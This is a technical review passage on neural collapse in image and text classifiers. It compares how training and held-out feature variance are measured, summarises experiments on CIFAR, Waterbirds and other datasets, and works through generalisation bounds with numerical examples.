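The usual formula for $\Sigma_W$ weights every example equally, so larger classes count for more. If one class has a variance of 0.1 and another 0.5, the pooled variance is 0.3 when the classes are equally large and 0.14 when the first is nine times larger. Computing each class's variance separately and then averaging over classes removes this difference. The bias corrections then use each class's sample size.

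A class can have the same number of images in the training and held-out sets but a different mixture of them. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) studies Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Only 5% of the landbirds in the training set appear against water, compared with half of those in the test set. If a network mapped all landbirds with the same type of background to a single point, and used the same two points in both sets, the variance within the class would still be about five times as large on the test set. Hill and colleagues avoid this by taking their held-out Waterbirds images from the training data before training.

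Near-duplicates cause the opposite problem. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used a network's features to find the closest training image to each CIFAR test image, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found duplicates or very similar training images for 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test set and 10% of the CIFAR-100 test set. On these images, a ResNet-110 had error rates of 0% and 2.9%, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% on the full test sets. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) applies a stricter standard and counts about 8% near-duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set.

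If the training examples have collapsed completely and the duplicates land on the same points, a 10% share of duplicates in the test set lowers its average squared distance from the training means by 10%. That is too little to hide a large gap, but it could matter when comparing two similar networks. Barz and Denzler's ciFAIR test sets replace the duplicates with new images.

The weak measure can also be wrong because k-means improves its centres step by step and can get stuck. With three tight clusters at 0, 1 and 10, a poor start can leave one centre at 0.5 to cover the first two clusters while the other two centres split the third. The average squared distance is then about 0.17 when it could be almost zero. Running k-means from many random starts and keeping the result with the smallest total squared distance makes this less likely. One of the starts should be the held-out class means.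 K-means never increases the total squared distance, so the result then cannot exceed the strong measure's total.

### Models too large for full covariance matrices

The pseudo-inverse metric normally requires two matrices, each with one row and one column per feature coordinate. Hill and colleagues list 100,352 coordinates for the ResNet-50 they used on Waterbirds, so the two matrices would need 150 GiB of memory. They propose a random estimate that needs only 2.3 MiB.

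The algorithm draws a random vector $z$ whose coordinates are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. It finds $x=\Sigma_B^\dagger z$ with an iterative solver, multiplies $x$ by $\Sigma_W$, and takes the inner product of the result with $z$. Products of different coordinates of $z$ average to zero, so the expected value of this inner product is exactly $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger)$. Averaging over $J$ random vectors and dividing by the number of classes gives the estimate. The algorithm never stores either matrix, because it can compute products such as $\Sigma_W x$ by going through the features one at a time.

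Hill and colleagues argue that the relative variance of the estimate shrinks as features gain more coordinates, so a few random vectors are enough for a large model. They used ten for images and three for text. But their argument assumes that the trace is spread over a number of directions that grows with the feature's length, whereas $\Sigma_B$ has at most K−1 directions with any variance. Their own variance formula, for normally distributed $z$, then implies a relative variance of at least

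$$\frac{2}{J(K-1)}$$

however long the features are. With two classes, the standard deviation is at least 45% of the true value for ten vectors and 82% for three. A twofold difference between training and held-out estimates from one network could easily be noise.

With so few classes the exact value is also cheap. For two classes, it needs only the variances along the line through the two means. For K classes, let $M$ have the centred class means divided by $\sqrt K$ as its columns, and let $G=M^\top M$, which is only K by K. Over $m$ examples with features $h_i$ and labels $y_i$,

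$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\left\|G^\dagger M^\top(h_i-\mu_{y_i})\right\|^2$$

This requires storing K vectors, which takes about 0.75 GiB for a thousand classes with the same ResNet-50 features. The random estimate is a better option with tens of thousands of classes, where storing all the means takes a lot of memory and the lower limit on the noise is small.

The number of coordinates also depends on the layer. The figure of 100,352 equals 2,048 × 7 × 7, which suggests that Hill and colleagues took the features before the network averages them over image positions. The final classifier receives only the 2,048 averages, for which the two full matrices would fit in 64 MiB.

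### Procedure and reporting

1. Remove near-duplicates from the held-out set, and check that its classes contain the same mixture of examples as the training set.
2. Load one checkpoint in evaluation mode and check the batch-normalisation layers.
3. Pass equal numbers of examples per class from both sets through the same preprocessing, and save the features that enter the final classifier.
4. Compute each class's mean and variance, average over classes, and correct for sample size.
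5. Repeat with new subsamples, compute a bootstrap interval for the held-out value, and repeat the whole measurement on several independently trained networks.

Without an agreed threshold, verdicts on collapse can mislead or contradict each other, as Kothapalli warns, so a paper should also give the numbers. Readers need:

- the formula, including the class centres and the denominator
- K, the number of examples per class in each set, and the no-class-structure value
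- the training and held-out values, with the interval and the spread across training runs
- the held-out variance and the shift from the training means, as separate numbers
- the accuracy on both sets
- the layer, checkpoint, preprocessing and any augmentation
- the number of k-means starts or random vectors, where the method uses them

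## What experiments find on training and held-out data

Experiments consistently find that when a network's training features collapse, its held-out features stay more spread out than its training features. Researchers disagree about whether the held-out features also collapse. Hui and colleagues conclude that they don't, while Galanti and colleagues conclude that collapse extends to new examples of the same classes. The measurements are compatible, and the researchers disagree mostly about what should count as collapse.

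### Fifteen networks on five datasets

Hui and colleagues used five image datasets with ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (photographs, with only 500 labelled training images per class). On each dataset they trained a ResNet, a DenseNet and a VGG network, three standard image-classifier designs. They trained each network for 80,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent with 128 images per step, or about 205 passes through CIFAR-10 and about 2,000 through STL-10. They did not augment the training images, so the networks received training and test images in the same form.

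All the networks reached zero training error and a training loss below $10^{-5}$. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the training variance ratio appeared to converge to zero. The held-out ratio did not, whether measured from the class means (the strong ratio) or from k-means centres (the weak ratio). For the other combinations of dataset and network, only the strong ratio was plotted, and on held-out data it stayed well above the training ratio and never became negligible.

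The training ratio did not always become negligible either. The paper gives two slightly different lists of exceptions. One includes VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and the other includes CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 without specifying a network.

Such exceptions can occur even when the training loss is tiny, because cross-entropy changes very little once the network classifies an example with confidence. If the score of the correct class exceeds each of the nine others by a margin $m$, the loss is about $9e^{-m}$, so a margin of 13.7 on every image gives a loss of $10^{-5}$. A margin of 13 on half the images and 26 on the other half gives almost the same average loss.

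Training collapse also goes further on some datasets than on others. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, the training-set pseudo-inverse metric fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and the CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues found that the spread within classes remains substantial and differs from class to class. Classes with low accuracy tend to have more variable features, and a ResNet-50's accuracy ranges from 16% on its worst ImageNet class to 100% on its best. A ratio averaged over all classes can hide these differences.

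### How much of the held-out spread comes from errors

It is not surprising that the strong ratio did not vanish, since test errors keep it above zero even when every feature sits exactly on a centre. The weak ratio is more informative because it would be zero in that case. Hui and colleagues found that it did not vanish either, so some held-out features must lie away from all ten centres. They show this only for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, though they say that the two ratios generally behaved alike. A k-means run that gets stuck in a poor solution would also raise the weak ratio, and they do not describe any precaution against this.

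Approximate values that Kothapalli reads off the plots in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* help to show how much the errors contribute. A fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 had a held-out nearest-class-centre accuracy of about 60% and a held-out CDNV of about 0.5. A convolutional network had an accuracy of about 85% and a CDNV of about 0.25.

With ten classes, complete collapse with errors spread evenly over the other nine centres would give a CDNV of 1.0 at 60% accuracy and 0.20 at 85%. The convolutional network's held-out features are therefore only slightly more spread out than its errors alone would make them. The fully connected network's CDNV is half the value for its accuracy, so its errors can't be spread evenly. Many of the misclassified images probably lie close to a boundary or belong to a few pairs of classes that the network often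 confuses.

Kothapalli also notes that when the fully connected network's training accuracy under the nearest-class-centre rule was about 60%, its training CDNV was about 0.5. By these two measures, the held-out features at the end of training resemble the training features at an earlier stage.

### The effect of training-set size

Hui and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. They trained a ResNet-18 on 12,500, 25,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, and a VGG-11 on subsets of FashionMNIST, and stopped each run when the training loss reached $10^{-6}$. With more data, the held-out ratio at the end of training was lower and the training ratio was higher. Ranking these networks by training collapse would therefore reverse their ranking by held-out collapse.

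Sampling bias can't explain the opposite trends. The smallest CIFAR-10 training set has 1,250 images per class, and with that many images the measured ratio is less than 0.2% below the true one for ratios up to 1. The test set can be the same for every run. The comparison also uses only end-of-training values, so it avoids the problem with the curves that measure early features against final class centres.

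The rise in the training ratio is harder to interpret. Networks that stop at the same loss may have trained for different numbers of steps or passes through the data, and they can differ in spread, as the example with margins of 13 and 26 shows. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that they could only measure collapse after a finite training time. If training continued forever, they would expect the training ratio to reach zero for every size of training set, while the held-out ratio would still depend on the size. They compare this to classification error, where a large enough network reaches zero training error on any amount of data, but its test error falls as the amount of data grows. On this view, the higher training ratios on larger sets show that collapse is less advanced when training stops, not that the ratio would stay higher if training continued.

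Larger training sets also improved generalisation, but Hui and colleagues caution against treating the lower held-out ratio as the cause. High variance within a class makes the network's decisions noisy, so they expect any model with lower test error to also have lower held-out variance.

### Evidence that collapse extends to new examples

Galanti and colleagues mainly studied why features learned on one set of classes help classify others. As part of that work, they measured the CDNV on training and test images of the classes the network had learned. Hui and colleagues list this work and a preliminary experiment by Han and colleagues among the few earlier studies of held-out features.

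Galanti and colleagues trained wide ResNets, and convolutional networks with the same structure but no shortcut connections between layers. They used up to 60 classes from mini-ImageNet, two datasets derived from CIFAR-100, or EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They averaged the results over 20 random initialisations.

The CDNV fell during training on both the training and the test images. They concluded from this that "neural collapse generalizes to new samples from the training classes". The values were higher for networks that learned more classes, which is a harder task, and smaller learning rates tended to lower them on both sets. They found the same pattern when they repeated the measurement with the trace of $\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$, so the choice of statistic is unlikely to explain why their conclusion differs from that of Hui and colleagues.

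CDNV can fall because the classes contract or because their means move apart. Galanti and colleagues tracked the smallest squared distance between two class means on one of the CIFAR datasets, and it tended to grow during training for both training and test images. At least part of the decrease in CDNV may therefore come from the growing distance between class means.

The held-out CDNV also stayed well above the training CDNV. Kothapalli's tenfold gap comes from these experiments, for networks trained on mini-ImageNet, and it resembles the gap in the plots by Hui and colleagues. Galanti and colleagues trained with random cropping. If they also measured the training CDNV on cropped images, the extra variation from cropping would have raised it somewhat, and the gap might have been larger on uncropped images.

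### Two meanings of collapse

Hui and colleagues define collapse as a limit. Let $S$ be a training set of $n$ examples drawn at random from the data distribution, and let $h_S^t(x)$ be the feature of input $x$ after $t$ training steps on $S$. Training collapse means that there are distinct points $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ such that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}h_S^t(x_i)=\mu_{y_i}\quad\text{for every training example }(x_i,y_i)$$

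Weak held-out collapse means that, for every size $n$ and almost every training set of that size, there are K distinct points such that a new input $x$ satisfies

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}h_S^t(x)\in\{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K\}$$

with probability 1. Strong held-out collapse replaces this condition with

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}h_S^t(x)=\mu_{y^*(x)},\qquad y^*(x)=\arg\max_y\,p(y\mid x)$$

Here $y^*(x)$ is the Bayes-optimal class, the most probable label for the input $x$. A classifier that always chose this class would have the lowest possible error.

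In both held-out definitions, the training time goes to infinity while the training set keeps its size. A made-up formula shows why this matters. Suppose the held-out ratio after $t$ steps on $n$ examples is

$$R(n,t)=\frac{20}{\sqrt n}+\frac{100}{t}$$

| Training examples | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
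| 40,000 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The ratio falls during training for every training set, and enough data and training steps can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Galanti and colleagues say that collapse generalises in this sense, and they support this with a bound on the held-out CDNV whose extra terms shrink as the number of examples per class grows. But no row of the table ends at zero, so the same formula fails Hui and colleagues' test. They chose this test because most of what is interesting about learning happens with limited data, and letting $n$ go to infinity would hide it. Their experiment with training sets of different sizes fits the pattern in the table's columns, and Kothapalli also thinks the two papers report the same effect of data.

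### Why strong held-out collapse is out of reach

Hui and colleagues argue that strong held-out collapse is impossible in practice. By definition, it must occur for every size of training set, including one with ten examples. A network trained on those ten examples would then map every new image to the point for its Bayes-optimal class, and anyone who knew which point belonged to which class could make the best possible prediction for each image.

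Missing classes make the requirement even less realistic. With ten equally common classes, a random training set of ten images includes every class about 0.04% of the time. In nearly every case, the network would have to map the images of at least one class to a separate point without having trained on any example of that class.

This argument is conclusive for the definition, but whether the strong ratio approaches zero for a particular network trained on all of CIFAR-10 is still an empirical question. That question also differs slightly from the one in the definition, because the measured ratio groups images by their actual labels, not their Bayes-optimal classes. If 5% of the labels differed from the Bayes-optimal class, and the differences were spread evenly over ten classes, a network with perfect strong collapse would still have a measured strong ratio of about 0.12.

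Weak held-out collapse is easier to achieve than strong collapse. Hui and colleagues show how to produce it in any trained classifier by appending layers that replace each feature with a code for the predicted class, leaving only K different features. The predictions don't change, and the weak ratio is zero whatever their accuracy. But they consider it unlikely that ordinary training would map a continuous range of images to K points without such a construction. Because weak collapse is possible in principle, its absence in the CIFAR-10 experiment is more informative about how networks behave than the absence of strong collapse.

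No experiment can observe the limit, and the learning rate schedule makes it harder to extrapolate from the curves. Hui and colleagues reduced the learning rate along a cosine curve to nearly zero, so the features almost stop moving near the end of training, even if they would have moved further at a higher rate. A flat held-out ratio at step 80,000 is therefore only weak evidence that the ratio would stay there with more training. The remaining test errors are a better reason to expect the strong ratio to stay above zero, since longer training is unlikely to remove all of them.

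A definition based on limits at least avoids having to choose a threshold. Kothapalli points out that the held-out ratios of the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are about as low as the training value for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, so under a fixed threshold either both count as collapsed or neither does. The comparison is only rough if the ImageNet value comes from the 2020 paper by Papyan and colleagues, which used the pseudo-inverse metric instead of the variance ratio.

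### Networks whose training features barely collapse

The gap between the two measurements can also be small because the training features have not collapsed much. Hill and colleagues observed this while studying last-layer retraining, which trains a network in the usual way and then refits only its final linear layer on held-out data. The method often improves accuracy on groups that are rare in the training set, such as landbirds photographed against water.

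Hill and colleagues' first explanation relied on the result of Hui and colleagues. If the training features of a class collapse to a mean that mostly reflects the common group, the final layer might learn a boundary that serves the rare group poorly. Held-out features would still be spread out, so refitting the layer on them might produce a better boundary. This explanation requires the training features to be much more collapsed than the held-out ones, so Hill and colleagues tested whether this was the case.

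They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that the network sorts by hair colour. They also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise toxic online comments in CivilComments and to decide in MultiNLI whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The pseudo-inverse metric on the training set fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual amount of training. On all four datasets, the training value was within a factor of ten of the held-out value, which they measured at the end of training. A Swin Transformer, a different type of image network, gave similar results on the two image datasets. They rejected the explanation based on collapse and attributed the success of retraining mainly to better group balance in the held-out sets.

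Values within a factor of ten of each other can still differ considerably. In the mini-ImageNet experiments, the held-out CDNV was about ten times the training CDNV, and Galanti and colleagues described those training features as collapsed. The random estimates by Hill and colleagues are also noisy. For two classes, even an average over three training runs has a standard deviation of at least 26% of the true value for images and 47% for text. The results are precise enough to rule out a hundredfold gap but not to show that the training and held-out values are equal.

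The training settings may help explain the limited collapse. Zhao and colleagues found that collapse depends on the optimiser, and Hill and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a weight decay of $10^{-4}$. With these values, weight decay shrinks the weights by about 0.01% over 100,000 steps. Their networks also started from pretrained weights and trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, whereas Hui and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on unaltered images.

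Another possible reason is that the measurements may not use the vectors that enter the final classifier. The ResNet-50 features appear to come from before the network averages over image positions, and the text features may include vectors that the classifier does not use. Hill and colleagues list 168,960 coordinates for CivilComments and 98,304 for MultiNLI, which equal 768 × 220 and 768 × 128. BERT produces a vector of length 768 for each token, or piece of text, in its input, but a BERT classifier normally uses only the vector for the first token. If the measurement covered every token, differences in wording could keep the metric high even when the vector that the classifier uses has collapsed. Repeating the measurement on that vector alone would show whether training collapse was really absent, and it would take little compute because each covariance matrix would have only 768 rows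 and columns.

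## When training collapse carries over to new examples

Training collapse is measured on images the network has already learned to classify, so it can affect held-out error only through the features of new images. For it to help, the spread within each class must stay small for new images, and a small spread must leave few images on the wrong side of a decision boundary. Galanti and colleagues, and Sakamoto and Sato, prove bounds for both steps. Their bounds apply to the population, the distribution from which training and held-out examples both come. With unlimited data, a held-out measurement would give the population variance.

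### From training spread to population spread

Let $V_{\text{train}}$ and $V_{\text{pop}}$ be the CDNV of two classes $i$ and $j$ on the training set and in the population. In Proposition 1 of Galanti and colleagues, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training examples:

$$V_{\text{pop}}\le (V_{\text{train}}+B)(1+A)^2$$

$A$ and $B$ depend on how much two averages change between the training set and the population. For each class $c$, let $\varepsilon_1^c$ be the distance between the training mean and the population mean $\mu_c$, and let $\varepsilon_2^c$ be the difference between the average squared lengths of the features. (Formally, they are the smallest limits on these differences that hold with high probability.) If the two class means are $D_{\text{train}}$ apart on the training set and $D_{\text{pop}}$ apart in the population, then

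$$A=\frac{\varepsilon_1^i+\varepsilon_1^j}{D_{\text{pop}}},\qquad B=\frac{\mathrm{avg}_{c\in\{i,j\}}\left[\varepsilon_2^c+2\|\mu_c\|\,\varepsilon_1^c+(\varepsilon_1^c)^2\right]}{D_{\text{train}}^2}$$

A class's variance is the average squared length of its features minus the squared length of their mean. Going from the training set to the population can therefore raise the variance by at most the expression in square brackets, which gives $B$. The distance between the two class means changes by at most $\varepsilon_1^i+\varepsilon_1^j$, so $D_{\text{train}}$ is at most $1+A$ times $D_{\text{pop}}$. This factor is squared in the bound because the CDNV has a squared distance in its denominator.

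In the two-class example with 10% errors, the training means are 1 and −1 and the population means are 0.8 and −0.8, so $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.2 for both classes. Every feature has length 1, so $\varepsilon_2$ is 0 for both. This gives $A=0.4/1.6=0.25$ and $B=0.36/4=0.09$. The bound is $0.09\times1.25^2=0.14$, which equals the population CDNV.

So the inequality can be perfectly tight. But estimating $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ requires held-out data, which could be used to estimate the population CDNV directly. To predict the population CDNV from the training set alone, one has to bound $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ using only the network's weights and the number of examples.

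Galanti and colleagues do this for fully connected ReLU networks, whose hidden units replace negative values with zero. Their bound uses the spectral norm of a weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Let $C$ be the product of the spectral norms of all the feature layers except the last, times the length of the longest row in the last one's weight matrix. With $p$ feature coordinates, $q$ layers of weights, $n$ training examples per class and inputs no longer than $B_x$, the bound has the form

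$$\varepsilon_1\le\frac{p\,(C+1)\,B_x}{\sqrt n}\left(3\sqrt q+2+\dots\right)$$

where the dots stand for terms that grow slowly with $p$, $C$ and the number of classes.

No coordinate of a feature can exceed $CB_x$, so no feature is longer than $\sqrt p\,CB_x$, and two averages of features can be at most $2\sqrt p\,CB_x$ apart. The bound improves on this trivial limit only if $n$ is greater than $p(3\sqrt q+2)^2/4$. For 512 coordinates and four layers, $n$ would have to exceed 8,192 examples per class even without the omitted terms, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000. A useful bound would have to be much smaller than the trivial limit, because $\varepsilon_1$ must be small compared with the distance between two classes, and classes are rarely as far apart as the weight norms allow.

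Galanti and colleagues argue that $A$ and $B$ are small if the features are properly normalised, because class means in a simplex frame then stay a constant distance apart. But normalising the features doesn't reduce $A$. If every feature becomes ten times longer, $\varepsilon_1$ and the distance between the means both grow tenfold, so their ratio stays the same.

Sakamoto and Sato avoid dividing by the distance between class means. They divide each class's variance by $B_g^2$, as in RNC1. Their Theorem 4.1 bounds the gap between the population and training values of this rescaled variance, for all classes at once, by a constant times

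$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\Pi B_x}{B_g}\,\Lambda\,\log n\,\sqrt{\log d}+\sqrt{\log\frac K\delta+\log\log(\Pi\Lambda)}\,\right]$$

Here $d$ is the size of the largest layer, counting the input but not the final scores, and $\Pi$ is the product of the spectral norms of the feature layers (or 1, if the product is smaller). $\Pi B_x$ is the greatest length a feature could have given these norms, and $B_g$ is the greatest length that features actually have, so their ratio is at least 1. The factor $\Lambda$ adds up, over the layers, a measure of how many directions each weight matrix acts on:

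$$\Lambda=\left(\sum_{\ell}\left(\frac{\|W_\ell\|_{2,1}}{\|W_\ell\|_2}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$$

where $\|W_\ell\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the lengths of the matrix's columns and $\|W_\ell\|_2$ is its spectral norm. This factor is also at least 1.

If the norms stay fixed, using four times as many examples halves the bound, apart from the logarithm. This agrees with Hui and colleagues, who found that held-out ratios fall as the training set grows. In practice, though, the norms may grow if fitting more examples requires larger weights.

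### How large the gap terms are

The proof of Theorem 4.1 contains explicit constants, so one can put numbers into it. The main term is at least

$$96\,\frac{\Pi B_x}{B_g}\,\Lambda\,\frac{\log n\,\sqrt{\log 2d}}{\sqrt n}$$

Sakamoto and Sato train a fully connected network on MNIST, with 784 input pixels and three hidden layers of 200 units. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per class. Even if $\Pi B_x/B_g$ and $\Lambda$ both had their smallest possible value of 1, the bound on the gap would be about 29. This rules nothing out, because every rescaled feature has length at most 1, so a rescaled variance can never exceed 1. Even reducing the bound to 1, which would also rule nothing out, would take about 19 million images per class with the same values.

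The real factors are larger than 1. If the weights are independent random numbers, as at the start of training, $\Lambda$ is about 770 for a network of this shape, and the bound is above 20,000. Training can reduce $\Lambda$ by concentrating each matrix on fewer directions, but not below 5.2 for three feature layers. The bound of Galanti and colleagues doesn't contain $\Lambda$, but it directly contains the number of feature coordinates.

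These terms are so large because the bounds must hold for every network with the given weight norms, including networks that memorise their training examples. Suppose two networks have the same norms and both collapse completely in training, but only one maps new images to the right points. The bound has the same value for both, so it must be large enough to cover the worse one.

Sakamoto and Sato say that their theorem justifies studying the training variance as a proxy for the population variance. It does so in the limit of very large training sets, provided the norm factors stay bounded. At the size of MNIST, however, the theorem allows any population variance even when the training variance is zero. Testing whether the proxy works for a particular network therefore requires held-out images.

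### From population spread to error

The second step starts from the population variance, however one came to know it. In Theorem 3.2, Sakamoto and Sato bound the error of the network's own last layer, which they assume has no biases. The boundary between classes $c$ and $k$ then passes through the origin, at right angles to $w_c-w_k$. Let $v_c$ be the population variance of class $c$, $\pi_c$ its share of the examples, and $M_{ck}$ the distance from its mean to this boundary, counted as zero if the mean is on the wrong side. The theorem is

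$$\text{error}\le\sum_{c=1}^K\pi_c\sum_{k\ne c}\frac{v_c}{v_c+M_{ck}^2}$$

The proof has three steps, and each one can make the bound looser:

1. A misclassified example has a higher score for some wrong class than for its own, so its class's error is at most the sum of the errors against each wrong class separately.
2. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a feature can lie at least $M_{ck}$ from the class mean in the direction of the boundary, given the variance in that direction.
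3. The total variance $v_c$ replaces the variance in that direction, which is never larger.

In the two-class example, $v$ is 0.36 and each mean is 0.8 from the boundary at 0. The bound is $0.36/(0.36+0.64)=36\%$, compared with an actual error of 10%. Adding the irrelevant second coordinate raises the variance to 1.36 and the bound to 68%, though no prediction changes. This extra looseness comes entirely from the third step, and the directional CDNV avoids it.

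For two classes that are mirror images with the boundary midway between them, $v/M^2$ is the variance ratio $r$, so the error is at most $r/(1+r)$. An error rate of $e$ therefore requires a ratio of at least $e/(1-e)$, however completely the training features have collapsed. This is the same minimum that the directional CDNV gave.

The alignment between the weights and the class means affects the bound through the distance $M_{ck}$. The earlier network that swaps the two classes on new examples has zero population variance, but both class means are on the wrong side of the boundary, so each fraction in the bound has its limiting value of 1.

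Sakamoto and Sato write that a lower within-class variance tightens the bound independently of the last layer's properties. This is true only if the class mean is on the correct side of the boundary and does not also move closer to it. If the network draws all its features towards the origin while one outlying input keeps $B_g$ fixed, RNC1 falls, but $v_c$ and $M_{ck}^2$ can shrink in proportion and leave the bound unchanged.

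### The nearest-centre bound

Galanti and colleagues bound the error of a different classifier. It keeps the network's features but discards the last layer, computes the mean feature of $n$ new labelled examples from each class, and assigns every further example to the nearest mean. For $k$ equally common classes, its expected error is at most

$$16\,(k-1)\left(1+\frac1n\right)\times\text{average CDNV}$$

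In the two-class example, the CDNV is 0.14 and the bound on the error rate is about 225% for large $n$. With ten labelled examples per class, it is 248%. Both values exceed 100%, so the bound is uninformative here. For two classes, the bound is informative only when the CDNV is below 1/16, and it guarantees an error of at most 10% only when the CDNV is below 0.00625.

The factor of 16 comes from the proof. Let $D$ be the distance between two class means. If the nearest-mean rule assigns an example from one class to the other, then either the example is at least $D/4$ from its own class mean, or the errors in the two estimated means add up to at least $D/2$. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be much larger than its average, bounds the probability of the first event by $16v/D^2$. The second event gives the $1/n$ term, because the average squared error of an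 estimated mean is $v/n$.

That last step requires labelled examples that were not used to train the features, because training means can be much further from the population means than $v/n$ implies. In the two-class example, they are 0.2 away however many training examples there are, since every training example sits exactly at 1 or −1.

The two error bounds therefore apply to different classifiers. For the network that swaps its two classes, the population CDNV is zero, and the bound of Galanti and colleagues correctly gives zero error for a classifier fitted to new labelled examples, even though the network's own last layer misclassifies every example. Low population CDNV guarantees that the features can support a good classifier, but guaranteeing that the network already has one also requires aligned weights.

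### Many classes

Both error bounds get worse as the number of classes grows, because both add up the possible errors against every wrong class. Suppose ten classes have collapsed onto a simplex frame centred at the origin, the weights line up with it, and 10% of held-out examples sit at wrong centres, spread evenly among them. The CDNV is then 0.12, Theorem 3.2 gives an error bound of 291%, and the nearest-centre bound is 1,721%.

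The bound doesn't need a sum over wrong classes when all the means are the same distance $D$ apart and the boundaries lie midway between them. A misclassified example must then be at least $D/2$ from its own class mean, whichever wrong class the network assigns it to. By Markov's inequality, the share of examples that far away is at most $4v/D^2$, which is four times the CDNV.

| Bound when the actual error is 10% | Two classes | Ten classes |
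|---|---|---|
| Sakamoto and Sato, Theorem 3.2 | 36% | 291% |
| Galanti and colleagues, large $n$ | 225% | 1,721% |
| Four times the CDNV, equal distances | 56% | 48% |

The last bound also gives a minimum CDNV for a given error rate. With ten classes in a simplex frame, a 10% error rate requires a CDNV of at least 0.025, which corresponds to a variance ratio of at least 0.056. This minimum ratio is about a fifth of the 0.27 that complete collapse with evenly spread errors would give.

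Measured CDNVs are far too large for the published bound to be informative. The convolutional network in Kothapalli's CIFAR-10 comparison has a held-out CDNV of about 0.25 and an error of about 15%, but the bound of Galanti and colleagues on that error is 3,600%. Four times the CDNV is 100%, which is also uninformative, though much closer to the actual error.

Galanti and colleagues also prove stronger bounds for the case where each class spreads equally in all $p$ dimensions. Only $1/p$ of a class's variance then lies along the line between two means, so $1/p$ replaces the 1 in the factor $1+1/n$. If the features are also normally distributed, the error falls exponentially as the ratio of $p$ to the CDNV increases.

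These assumptions probably fail for held-out features, since a misclassified image tends to lie in the direction of one particular class. If the 512-dimensional CIFAR-10 features were spread equally in all directions, a CDNV of 0.25 would limit the error to about 7% for large $n$, but the network's actual error was 15%.

### Putting the steps together

Theorem 3.2 guarantees an error of at most 10% for two symmetric classes only if the population variance ratio is at most 0.11. If the training features have collapsed completely, the gap between training and population can be as large as 0.11. But with 6,000 examples per class, the smallest gap that Theorem 4.1 could guarantee is about 29, which is more than 250 times too large. A small population spread and aligned weights therefore guarantee low error, but a small training spread can replace the small population spread only if the gap terms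 are also small, which Theorem 4.1 cannot establish for networks and datasets of ordinary size.

Even when the guarantee fails, the gap may well be small for networks that practitioners train, and test accuracy on MNIST or CIFAR-10 suggests that it often is. But the reason would have to be something other than weight norms and sample sizes, such as the structure of the data or the solutions that training tends to find.

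### Collapse when the classes overlap

The unconstrained features model leaves out the inputs, and *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) states that the model has "no hope of generalizing to a test set". In *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, Hong and Ling (2024) include the inputs by analysing ReLU networks with two or three layers of weights, trained on a given dataset with classes of equal size.

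The analysis concerns the global minimum of the training loss plus two penalties, one on the squared size of the last layer's weights and one on the squared lengths of the training features. The second penalty replaces ordinary weight decay because it is easier to analyse. Collapse here means that all training examples in a class have the same feature vector and that the class means are at right angles to each other. Because ReLU features have no negative coordinates, the class means form a simplex frame only after centring.

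Hong and Ling first solve the problem with freely chosen non-negative features. For squared error, with penalty strengths $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ and $n$ examples in each of $K$ classes, every training example ends with a score of

$$1-K\sqrt{n\,\lambda_W\lambda_H}$$

for its own class and 0 for the others, provided that this value is positive. If the penalties are too strong for that, all the features shrink to zero. The score depends only on the number of classes, the number of examples and the penalties. Any network flexible enough to reach this minimum therefore has the same training geometry on clearly separated classes as on classes that overlap heavily.

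Hong and Ling find that a three-layer network is flexible enough to collapse whenever its first layer is sufficiently wide. With two layers, width alone is not enough, and the condition they give for collapse involves the input dimension, the sample size and the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how far apart the classes are compared with the variation within them.

The input dimension matters because a two-layer network has only one layer of weights before its features. If the inputs have at least as many coordinates as there are training examples, and no input is a weighted sum of the others, that layer can map each example to any point, whatever its label. With fewer coordinates, the layer is more constrained, and collapse depends mainly on whether inputs from the same class are already close together.

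Hong and Ling study data from a Gaussian mixture, where each class is a normally distributed cloud of inputs. They show that generalisation depends mainly on the signal-to-noise ratio, even when collapse occurs. If the ratio is too low, a fully collapsed network can still generalise badly.

In a two-class mixture, the overlap between classes limits what any network can do. Suppose each class is a cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best possible classifier gets 2.3% of new examples wrong if the centres are 4 apart, and 15.9% wrong if they are 2 apart. A wide enough three-layer network could have a training ratio of zero in both cases. But by the backward reading of Theorem 3.2, its held-out ratio would be at least 0.02 in the first case and 0.19 in the second, assuming symmetric features and a boundary midway between the means.

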